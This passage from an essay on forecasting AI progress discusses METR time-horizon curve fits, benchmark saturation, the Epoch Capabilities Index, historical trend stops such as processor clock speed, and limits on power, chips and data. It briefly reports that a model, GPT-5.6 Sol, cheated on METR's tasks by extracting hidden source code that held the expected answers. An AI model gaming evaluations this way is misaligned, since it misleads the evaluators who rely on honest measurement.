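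None of these is conclusive alone, but together they are very hard to reconcile with an inflection point in June 2025. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point, but the horizon rose about fourfold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and at least fivefold from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview.

This refutes the timing of one fit. A logistic curve fitted to the longer series will have a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, and it may be correct.

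The two-part model's forecast was also too low, as was that of the trend it was meant to challenge. Starting from GPT-5's three-hour horizon, doubling every seven months gives about seven hours by May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker, while doubling every four months gives 14 hours. It is unclear from the horizons alone whether the extra growth came from reasoning training or a newer technique, so the question about the next breakthrough is still open.

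### Four shapes that fit the same record

A fairer test would fit several curve shapes with the same method and compare them on the same score. Moss did this in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a method that examiners have long used to score exams. It assigns each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimates them together from which models passed which tasks. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty.

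Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability here corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability is an exponential in hours. The quadratic shape grows faster than that, the power law can grow faster or slower, and the saturating shape is an S-curve that levels off. (Ge and colleagues put their S-curve on the horizon itself, so the two ceilings are not the same formula.)

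All four shapes fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as too little to choose between them. Their forecasts did differ. The table shows when each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one working month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Shape of growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
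| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The intervals for the first three shapes are a little misleading, because each assumes that its shape is correct. A forecaster who doesn't know the shape has to spread the probability over all four rows, including the one with no date. Moss says that prior beliefs decide the answer. The clearest example is a fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitting it left the estimate of that date where Moss's assumptions had put it, so the data are as poor at excluding an explosion as they are at excluding a ceiling.

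However, when Moss fitted a power law that allowed growth to be faster or slower than exponential, the data favoured faster growth and gave no support to slower growth. This doesn't rule out an S-shaped curve, which can rise steeply through the whole record and flatten just afterwards.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all the shapes with the older models included. Their scores then differed by only about three points, so the longer record separated the shapes less than the researcher had expected. The older models also add a visible kink, around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that no single smooth curve fits well.

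The rest of the exchange concerned Moss's claim that METR's horizons at an 80% success rate were about ten times too long, because METR ignored how much tasks of the same length vary. METR's researcher answered that its simpler method already accounts for most of that variation, and Moss withdrew part of the criticism. They still disagreed on the numbers, with Moss getting about 5 minutes for the newest model in the data and METR getting 42. A statistician who does some work for METR had built another version, whose results for recent models were about double METR's.

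The statistician suspected that the gap came from tasks that no person had completed. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. On tasks with both, about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. An error that is proportionally the same at every task length moves the whole line up or down, and Moss estimates that this would shift forecast dates by about a year. An error that grew with task length would be worse. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

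### When the test runs out

A test scored as a percentage produces an S-curve even if the ability of the systems taking it rises at a constant rate forever. The score on a fixed set of questions climbs slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattens just below 100%. The flattening comes from the test's maximum score, but someone who sees only the scores could easily mistake it for the end of progress.

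METR designed the time horizon to avoid this, since hours have no upper limit, but its tasks only go up to a certain length. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, and a strong enough agent fails hardly any.

The limits of a test can produce a flat line in two ways. If METR can say only that a model's time horizon is at least 16 hours, a much better model may get the same entry, and the chart will show no improvement. Defective tasks can also flatten the line. If 2% of a test's tasks are broken, no system can score above 98%, and METR's author notes that every model's 99% time horizon would then be zero. The test has only five tasks at the top of its range, so one broken task would affect a fifth of the evidence there.

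A test that has become too easy can also make progress look too fast. When an agent completes some of the hardest tasks, the results do little to limit how high the estimate can go, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated. These estimates are four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at recent rates. Both an S-curve and an accelerating curve would fit easily between them.

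The remedy is to test models on harder tasks. In September, METR (2026) used five demanding tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially on tasks far longer than the old ones.

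When METR extended the test, it found that progress had not stopped at 16 hours, but the new tasks showed weaknesses elsewhere. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes a check, but rewarding judgement is much harder because success is ill-defined or slow to appear. If the horizon depends on tasks that a computer can mark, it could keep rising after progress on other work has slowed.

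### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, should be less affected by benchmark saturation because it combines many benchmarks into one score. When the best models all reach the top of one test, harder tests can still separate them. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol.

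The frontier of the index shows no levelling off either. Epoch estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for OpenAI's internal version. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, which is also Moss's estimate for the exponential fit at 50% success. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not independent, because the rule was derived from the models that METR had measured.

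A straight line in index points is weaker evidence for exponential growth than it might seem. Gregory Lewis argues, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, that benchmark scores may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. If so, stretching one end of the vertical axis could turn a straight line into an S-curve, or the reverse, without changing the models' order. Questions such as whether progress is accelerating or stalling then have no answer until somebody justifies the scale. The time horizon at least has a natural unit, although equal increases in it are not equally difficult either.

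Anthropic's version of the index shows an upward break. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and as of October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't easily check that, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. Naam adds that much of the apparent acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with competitors. That would explain why Anthropic's scores rose so much faster while the frontier, which follows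 the best model from any company, rose at nearly its usual rate.

### Real work inside the laboratories

Naam's main complaint is that benchmark horizons are far longer than the tasks AI can handle in practice. He calculates from figures OpenAI and Google published about their own research that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

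OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than the March agents had on tasks half as long. At this level of reliability, the length of task the agents could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. But their 50% horizon was still only around two or three hours, while tests on METR's tasks had already put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more.

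In records of real work, agents' success rate can stall even as the agents improve, because researchers may give better agents harder or vaguer assignments. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed for this reason. To rule this out, a forecaster would have to give old and new agents the same assignments.

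## Other technologies: which trends stopped, and who saw it coming

Frontier AI's trends are still continuing, so nobody can yet check who was right about how they end. Some older technologies have already stopped following their trends, and the people who built them wrote down what they expected. Their forecasts show whether understanding the mechanism helped them foresee a change that extrapolating the curve would have missed.

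The best-documented case is processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, reported that Intel's clock speeds had risen fiftyfold in a decade. Five years later, the chip designer Naffziger (2006) explained to engineers why the increases had "leveled off" at around 4 GHz (4 billion steps per second).

### Why smaller transistors stopped giving faster clocks

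Chips got faster largely because transistors, the switches they are made of, got smaller. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink one without spoiling it. If engineers divide every dimension and every voltage by a factor $\kappa$, and make the silicon's added impurities $\kappa$ times denser, the same area holds $\kappa^2$ times as many transistors. Each can switch $\kappa$ times as often, and each switch takes $1/\kappa^3$ of the energy. The heat per unit of area therefore changes by

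$$\kappa^2 \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{\kappa^3} = 1$$

which means that it does not change at all. With a typical $\kappa$ of 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, and ran no hotter.

This works only while voltages keep falling, including the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on. A transistor that is off still lets through a little current, called leakage. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold, which was once around 800 millivolts. Suppose leakage wastes a millionth of a chip's power at that level. At 400 millivolts it wastes only about 1%, but at 200 millivolts it wastes as much as the chip uses for everything else. A chart of clock speeds would show no sign of the problem for most of the time the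 threshold was falling.

Leakage became too large to ignore in the early 2000s, so designers stopped lowering the threshold. They also had to keep the supply voltage up, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. With a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of $\kappa$, so a chip with twice as many transistors and a clock 1.4 times as fast needs twice the power.

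Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than the 1974 rules allowed. *System Drivers* (2001), part of the chip industry's joint International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), attributed the usual doubling of clock speed per generation to two factors of roughly 1.4, one from faster transistors and the other from dividing the work into smaller steps that each took less time. Dividing the work this way used a lot of power. The National Research Council gives the example of Intel's Pentium 4, which was about six times as fast as the much older i486 would have been in the same manufacturing technology, and used 23 times the power. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, estimated that the power used per unit of chip area had risen thirtyfold, mostly through changes of this kind.

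Air can cool a chip that uses up to about 130 watts. For years designers built chips that used more and more power, moving closer to that limit. A chart of power consumption showed how much room was left, which the clock-speed curve could not show.

Clock speeds also stopped rising for commercial reasons. Liquid cooling would have allowed faster clocks, but few buyers would have paid for it. Faster clocks were also becoming less useful. Gelsinger pointed out that clocks had sped up fiftyfold while the time to fetch data from main memory had hardly changed, so a processor could now have run hundreds of instructions during a single fetch, instead of a few. The limit also depended on what the chip was for, which Dennard, Solomon and colleagues (2001) included in their analysis in *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies*. A phone has to stay cool enough to hold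 comfortably, so its chip reaches its power limit long before a server's does.

### The cause was known, but not the date

Dennard and colleagues had themselves pointed out the leakage problem, warning in their 1974 paper that the behaviour of a transistor below its threshold "does not scale as desired". They considered cooling the chip to compensate and rejected the idea. But they treated leakage mainly as a concern for memory chips and gave no date.

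A later review of the episode, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, concludes that engineers knew about these limits long before they mattered, and were mainly uncertain whether someone would find a way around them. It cites a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, that judged leakage fairly harmless until 2004. The paper's guidelines ended in 2004, so the date is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears.

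Two forecasts from just before the stop included both a warning about power and a prediction of much faster clocks. Gelsinger, then at Intel, extended the existing trends in transistors, chip size, voltage and clock speed, and found that they implied impossible levels of power by 2008. He wrote that "business as usual" would not work, but at the end of the same paper he predicted clocks of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. According to the text of the 2001 roadmap, existing designs would exceed power limits more than twentyfold by the end of the period it covered, but its table of clock speeds, reproduced in Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), rises to almost 29 GHz in 2016. The table below adds the 1999 edition, as reported in Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), and the 2007 edition, which came after the stop.

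| Forecast | Cause of trouble named | Date attached to it | Expected clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard and colleagues, 1974 | leakage | none | none |
| Roadmap, 1999 edition | requirements with no known solution | 2005 | 4.15 GHz in 2005 |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | total power | by 2008, if trends continued | 20 to 30 GHz in 2010 |
| Roadmap, 2001 edition | smaller steps running out | around 2004 | 5.2 GHz in 2005 |
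| The same edition | power | 20 times over the limit by 2016 | 11.5 GHz in 2010, 28.8 GHz in 2016 |
| Roadmap, 2007 edition | power | already binding | 4.7 GHz in 2007, then at most 1.25 times more per generation |

One of these warnings gave what critics of extrapolation ask for, a driver with a measurable limit and a date, and it proved about right. The roadmap's engineers measured the length of a clock step in units of the delay of one simple circuit. A step had shrunk from 32 such delays to 26 in a single generation, and below about 16 there would not be enough time for basic operations such as adding two numbers. Shortening the step could therefore raise clock speed only by a further factor of about 1.6, and the engineers expected designers to use that up in the generation due in 2004.

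There was no such count for the other driver, faster transistors, so the roadmap projected that their speed would keep rising at the usual rate. Its own figures included the drawback, a thousandfold rise in leakage from the fastest transistors between 2001 and 2016.

It would be unfair to score these tables purely as predictions, because they also set out what suppliers would have to achieve for progress to continue. The engineers marked in red the requirements that nobody knew how to meet. Kahng, who chaired the design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's internal tensions. Gelsinger did call his figure a prediction, but he had a reason to be bold, because an earlier Intel forecast had been several times too low. In 1989 the company had extrapolated twenty years of data and predicted that the processor of 2000 would run at 250 MHz.

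The industry had also learned from experience to discount warnings. *limits of computing*, a magazine article from the 1990s, observes that every few years somebody predicted an end to the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and that all of these predictions had so far been wrong. The roadmap put a date on only one limit, and that warning was also wrong. The 1999 edition warned that transistor shrinking could stall by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Transistors kept shrinking because engineers found new materials for the insulating layer that had worried them most. But clock speeds stopped rising at almost exactly the time the roadmap had given for the end of shrinking. As late as July 2005, an industry representative quoted in *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) was calling the next roadmap "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling.

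Knowing the mechanism helped identify the cause thirty years ahead, and by 2001 anyone who extended the power curve could see that something had to change before the end of the decade. But it didn't show what would change. Power could have stopped the growth in transistors or in clock speed, or neither if a cooler kind of switch had been developed. Judging by their published numbers, most insiders expected such a switch to keep both trends going.

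### Aircraft speed

Aircraft are a harder case for anyone who hopes to find the end of a trend in physics. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. He calls the last generation ramjets, puts its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and says that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to go further. (The speed matches the record that the SR-71 set in 1976. Its engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at full speed, so the label is loose.)

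Alexander thinks an engineer could have calculated the engine's limit, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. The economist's prediction is much easier to make in hindsight, because governments had paid for one new generation after another until the record stopped rising.

For airliners, demand mattered more than any engine limit. An airliner takes about six hours to fly 5,500 km at 900 km/h. Doubling its speed saves three hours, and doubling it again saves only another hour and a half, while air resistance at a given height rises roughly with the square of the speed. Airlines chose to save fuel, and their aircraft still cruise below the speed of sound. The American ban on supersonic civil flights over land, which dates from 1973 and which some people blame, must have discouraged manufacturers too. But the speed record for military aircraft, which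 were the fastest, also stopped rising, and the ban never applied to them.

A forecaster in 1965 who understood jet engines perfectly could still have failed to predict that aircraft speeds would stop rising, because that depended on what airlines and air forces would be willing to buy. The speed records until then came from years when someone was willing to buy faster aircraft.

### Solar power and the opposite mistake

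Some forecasters predict that a trend will stop when it doesn't. Alexander gives the example of solar power. A. E. Hoekstra compared projections from the International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook with what happened. Successive editions showed the growth of solar installations levelling off from about the year of publication, but the installations kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake about countries with falling birth rates, repeatedly projecting that the fall would slow down sooner than it did.

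The agency replies that its scenarios are not predictions. Each scenario works out what would follow from a given set of policies, so it is not wrong if governments then adopt stronger ones. This is a fair defence of any single edition, and much the same defence is available for the chip roadmap. It is weaker for a long series of editions that all miss in the same direction. If policies keep getting stronger and panels keep getting cheaper, a scenario that holds conditions fixed is a poor guide to the future, even if it is not called a prediction. Extending the past growth trend would have given readers a better forecast of solar power.

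Both groups of experts knew their industries well, but they erred in opposite directions. The chip engineers could see a limit and assumed that somebody would get round it, while the energy analysts assumed a slowdown that the record gave no evidence for. Both groups knew from their expertise which conditions mattered, but they could not tell from it whether those conditions would change.

### Testing the forecasts in bulk

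A few famous cases can support almost any conclusion, since people remember the dramatic ones. Two studies tried to be more systematic by hindcasting. In hindcasting, a researcher takes a technology's cost record, hides everything after some year, fits a formula to the earlier data, and compares its forecast with the hidden data. Repeating this for every possible year and many technologies gives thousands of forecasts whose errors are known.

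In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power law of the total quantity ever produced. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grew exponentially. When it does, Wright's law also makes cost fall exponentially with time, so the two laws trace nearly the same curve. They would diverge if production stalled, which is when a forecaster most needs to know whether production or time drives the fall in cost.

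Farmer and François Lafond followed this up in 2016 with 53 technologies, and asked how quickly the errors of a simple exponential forecast grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock that never wears off. In the simplest version of such a model, a forecast made $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ years of data has an error with variance

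$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from the shocks still to come. The second comes from having misjudged the slope, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. With fifteen years of data and yearly shocks of 10%, which are made-up values, the typical error is a factor of 1.3 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 2 after twenty. Their fuller model, which lets the shocks in neighbouring years be related, described the actual hindcasting errors well.

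This is good evidence for extrapolation as a default, because it shows that technological progress has not been so erratic that past rates are useless. But a random walk with a fixed drift does not allow for the trend to stop. If a quantity has doubled every two years, as clock speeds nearly did in the 1990s, and then stays flat for five, the old trend ends up 5.7 times too high. Under the model in the example above, the typical error five years ahead is a factor of 1.3, so an error as large as the one that occurred with clock speeds should almost never happen.

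The choice of technologies also makes the method look better than it is. People keep long cost records for products that continue to sell, so a technology that stalled early and disappeared is less likely to be in the database. Most of the series also measure what a product costs, while AI forecasts are about what it can do. Costs can keep falling after performance stops improving, as when flights get cheaper but no faster.

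### Does a replacement arrive in time?

A reasonable general argument supports the chip engineers' bet on a way round the power limit. Analysts study the drivers they can see, and those drivers do have limits, but then something the analysts hadn't considered takes over and the trend people cared about continues. On this view, the visible driver was only part of the cause, and the trend also depended on something vaguer and more durable, such as strong incentives to find another way. Eric Drexler makes a related point about AI, which he expects to bypass apparent barriers instead of overcoming them. He argues that obstacles are concrete and easy to list while the alternatives are not, so a careful analyst will tend to be too pessimistic. If so, a naive forecast that the curve will continue deserves some weight even when its defenders are wrong about the reasons.

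Critics reply that a replacement may not arrive on time. A series of S-curves can include long flat stretches, and the argument gives no way to estimate their length. The theorem about multiplied S-curves avoids this problem only by assuming that the curves are evenly spaced. Critics also ask which trends the claim of a good track record refers to. World population, often cited as an exponential trend that sceptics wrongly expected to stop, has grown in close to a straight line since its growth rate peaked about sixty years ago, adding roughly a billion people every twelve years. Someone who extrapolated Spain's economy in 2009 would have been badly wrong for a decade.

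Funding for AI and interest in it collapsed in two "AI winters", usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. These look like long plateaus in progress, but the playing strength of chess programs shows no obvious sign of either.

Computing has the longest record on which to test this, and it includes at least two cases of one technology taking over from another. In the early 1980s, chips were running into a power crisis because their standard circuits, called nMOS, drew current even when idle. Chipmakers switched to CMOS circuits, which use power mainly when they switch, and according to Horowitz and colleagues this cut a processor's consumption roughly tenfold. Naffziger summed up such episodes by saying "we've been bailed out by technology in the past". But Gelsinger notes that the clock speeds of Intel's leading processors flattened in the mid-1980s and picked up again only in the 1990s,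 after the change to CMOS. Anyone who trusted the long-run trend was eventually right, but had to wait several years.

When leakage ended the next run, no cooler switch was ready. Many of the candidates also control a flow of electrons over an energy barrier, so the National Research Council expected them to meet power limits of their own. Chipmakers turned instead to multicore chips, which have several processors working side by side. The power a circuit uses is proportional to its size, its clock speed and the square of its voltage. Two processors at half the speed and half the voltage can therefore do the work of one using a quarter of the power. But this gain depends on lowering the voltage, which leakage had made difficult, so the Council warned in 2011 that multicore chips would hit a power limit too. Multicore chips also help only with work that can be divided among processors.

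Whether the trend outlived its driver therefore depends on which trend one means:

| Measure | What happened around 2005 |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | kept growing |
| Clock speed | stopped |
| Speed of a single program | had grown over 50% a year, then slowed sharply |
| Total work per chip, for tasks that can be divided | kept growing, with more processors |

Defenders of extrapolation can cite the first and last rows, along with a century of exponential growth in overall computing performance through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Critics can cite the middle two rows, which cover the same chips. For neural networks, the measure that survived was largely the one that mattered, because their calculations divide easily, but no replacement came for programs that had to run in sequence. Since it is easy to decide afterwards that the surviving measure was the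 important one, a claim that "the trend" will outlast its drivers can be tested only if its author names the measure in advance.

The replacements that succeeded in computing did not surprise specialists. CMOS dated from 1963, some twenty years before the industry needed it. Researchers had been arguing for multicore chips since the mid-1990s, and Gelsinger and the 2001 roadmap both recommended them. Work on the new insulating materials also began in the mid-1990s, and Intel brought them to market in 2007. In each case, people outside the mainstream had a decade or more to develop the idea while the old driver was still working. To judge whether a replacement is likely to be on time, a forecaster can therefore ask whether anything comparable is already working in a laboratory when a driver nears its limit. The answer will be imperfect, because these examples include only ideas that succeeded,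 and in 1995 it would have been hard to tell them from the ones that did not.

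## Studies of inputs: power, chips, data, money and decisions as limits

Gelsinger based his warning about processors on a calculation of how much power the next few generations would use. Forecasters can do the same for AI by picking a point further along the curve, calculating the resources needed to reach it, and comparing them with the likely supply.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) applies this method to training compute. The largest runs had reached about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and were growing fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate gives

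$$5 \times 10^{25} \times 4^6 \approx 2 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch asked whether electric power, chip production, data or delays inside a training run would prevent a run of that size by 2030.

### Four ceilings for 2030

Epoch based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves a demand of about 6 gigawatts (GW), roughly six times what a large aluminium smelter uses.

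Supply is less certain. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, it could use about 8 GW, spread over many sites.

AI gets only the capacity that other uses leave, so the result is very sensitive to how fast total capacity grows. At 10% a year, about 11 GW would be left for AI, and at 20%, about 59 GW. Epoch estimates that a single training run could use 2 to 45 GW, enough for $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP.

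The same run would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent, when Nvidia was expected to ship up to 2 million in a year. The main obstacles were shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of packaging, the step that joins memory to processor. Silicon was less of a constraint, since 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. Epoch expected output to grow by between 30% and 100% a year. Over six years, output would grow about 5-fold at the lower rate and 64-fold at the higher one, which explains much of the width of the final range.

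For data, the calculation uses the Chinchilla proportions of 20 tokens for each parameter. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a dataset of $D$ tokens supports a run of

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Images and video could add to this, but nobody knows how many text tokens an image is equivalent to, and Epoch's guesses range from 2 to 290. Training compute grows with the square of the data, so if the token count is uncertain by a factor of 50, the FLOP estimate is uncertain by a factor of a few thousand.

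The last ceiling comes from time. A model works through its layers one after another, and training works through batches of text one after another, so a run lasts at least

$$\text{batches} \times \text{layers} \times \text{minimum time per layer}$$

On 2024 hardware, that minimum was at least 110 millionths of a second. Bigger models have more layers and need more text. Developers can process more text in each batch, but enlarging batches beyond a certain size helps very little. A run of nine months or less therefore has a maximum size, though current runs are far below it.

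| Constraint | Ceiling by 2030, in FLOP | Ratio of high to low | A main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ | 100 | capacity left over from other uses |
| Chips | $1 \times 10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ | 50 | growth in packaging and memory |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ | 3,000 | value of images and video |
| Delays | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $1 \times 10^{32}$ | 30 | how large batches can get |

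Epoch concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. The low end of its range for power is a tenth of what the trend requires.

These ranges are very wide, but less so when converted into dates. If compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 100 is 3.3 years of growth, and a factor of 3,000 is less than six. As long as consumption keeps growing quickly, a large error in an input's ceiling causes only a moderate error in the date it is reached. Fitting an S-curve is more sensitive to error, since small errors in the data produce large ones in the estimated ceiling.

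The chips for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch's study deliberately left out whether anyone would pay for them.

### How the date for running out of text moved

Researchers have been predicting limits on text for longer than on any other input. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the world had about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and well-filtered web pages. This stock was growing by 4 to 5% a year, while training datasets were growing by more than 50%. They concluded that developers would almost surely exhaust the stock before 2027, with a central estimate of 2024.

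The forecast was out of date by April 2024. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Stanford's AI Index included a warning, based on Epoch's work, that companies could run out of text within months, but Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, was then saying that enough public text would remain for another five or six years.

In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a new version of *Will we run out of data?* with a revised estimate of the usable stock of data: 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

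The earlier figure had been about 10 trillion tokens. Most of the difference came from two findings. Carefully filtered web pages can make better training material than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues had also shown that models can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised it another two to five times. Although the estimated stock grew thirtyfold, the projected date for running out of text moved by only four years.

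The date when training text runs out also depends on how much of it developers use for each model. A small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a large model of equal ability, so companies often use more text than the Chinchilla proportions suggest. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they trained models on five times as many tokens per parameter as those proportions suggest, and by 2025 if they trained them on a hundred times as many.

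Progress could continue for a while after that date. Developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed body of text, which by the Chinchilla formula would bring gains equal to those from up to a hundredfold increase in ordinary training compute before levelling off. They could also look for more text. Villalobos and colleagues found that using private messages and closed social networks might triple the raw stock, but would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and badly violate people's privacy. They also calculated that ten million people paid to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

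They were more hopeful about text written by AI models. It had worked in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but the evidence from other fields was mixed. They still expected some substitute to succeed, mainly because laboratories would spend much more on finding one once human-written text became scarce.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued in 2024 that more data always exists, though each addition costs more money and meets more public resistance. YouTube has 150 billion minutes of video, but the newsletter estimated that the usable speech in it amounts to far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used for Llama 3. On this view, developers stop adding data when it costs more than the resulting improvement is worth to them. That seems right, and it makes it harder to predict when they will reach the limit, because that depends on how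 much they expect to earn.

### When a fast-growing input catches up

An input study can also predict a change of slope from growth rates alone. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) did this for reasoning training, in which models practise on hard problems. Reasoning training was then growing much faster than training as a whole. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much reasoning training as o1, which was released four months earlier.

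Reasoning training could keep growing tenfold every four months only while it used much less compute than the largest training runs. The best public figure for its size came from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose R1 model used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on reasoning training, at a cost of roughly a million dollars. The largest training runs of any kind then used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, or about 170 times as much. That rate is a thousandfold a year, compared with fourfold for training as a whole, so the gap would shrink 250-fold a year and close in about eleven months.

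Reasoning training would then be as large as everything else and could not grow faster than the total. Epoch expected this by about 2026 and thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

Epoch acknowledged that most of the gains might have come from better data and methods, in which case its prediction could be wrong and the gains could continue after compute growth slowed. It also noted that reasoning training could stall sooner, because there may not be enough varied problems with checkable answers.

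### From slower compute to slower progress

Suppose a limit does bind and compute grows more slowly. To say what happens to capabilities, a forecaster needs a formula that connects the two. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, proposed one for METR's time horizon $Y$. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$. Algorithms in turn improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, $E$:

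$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

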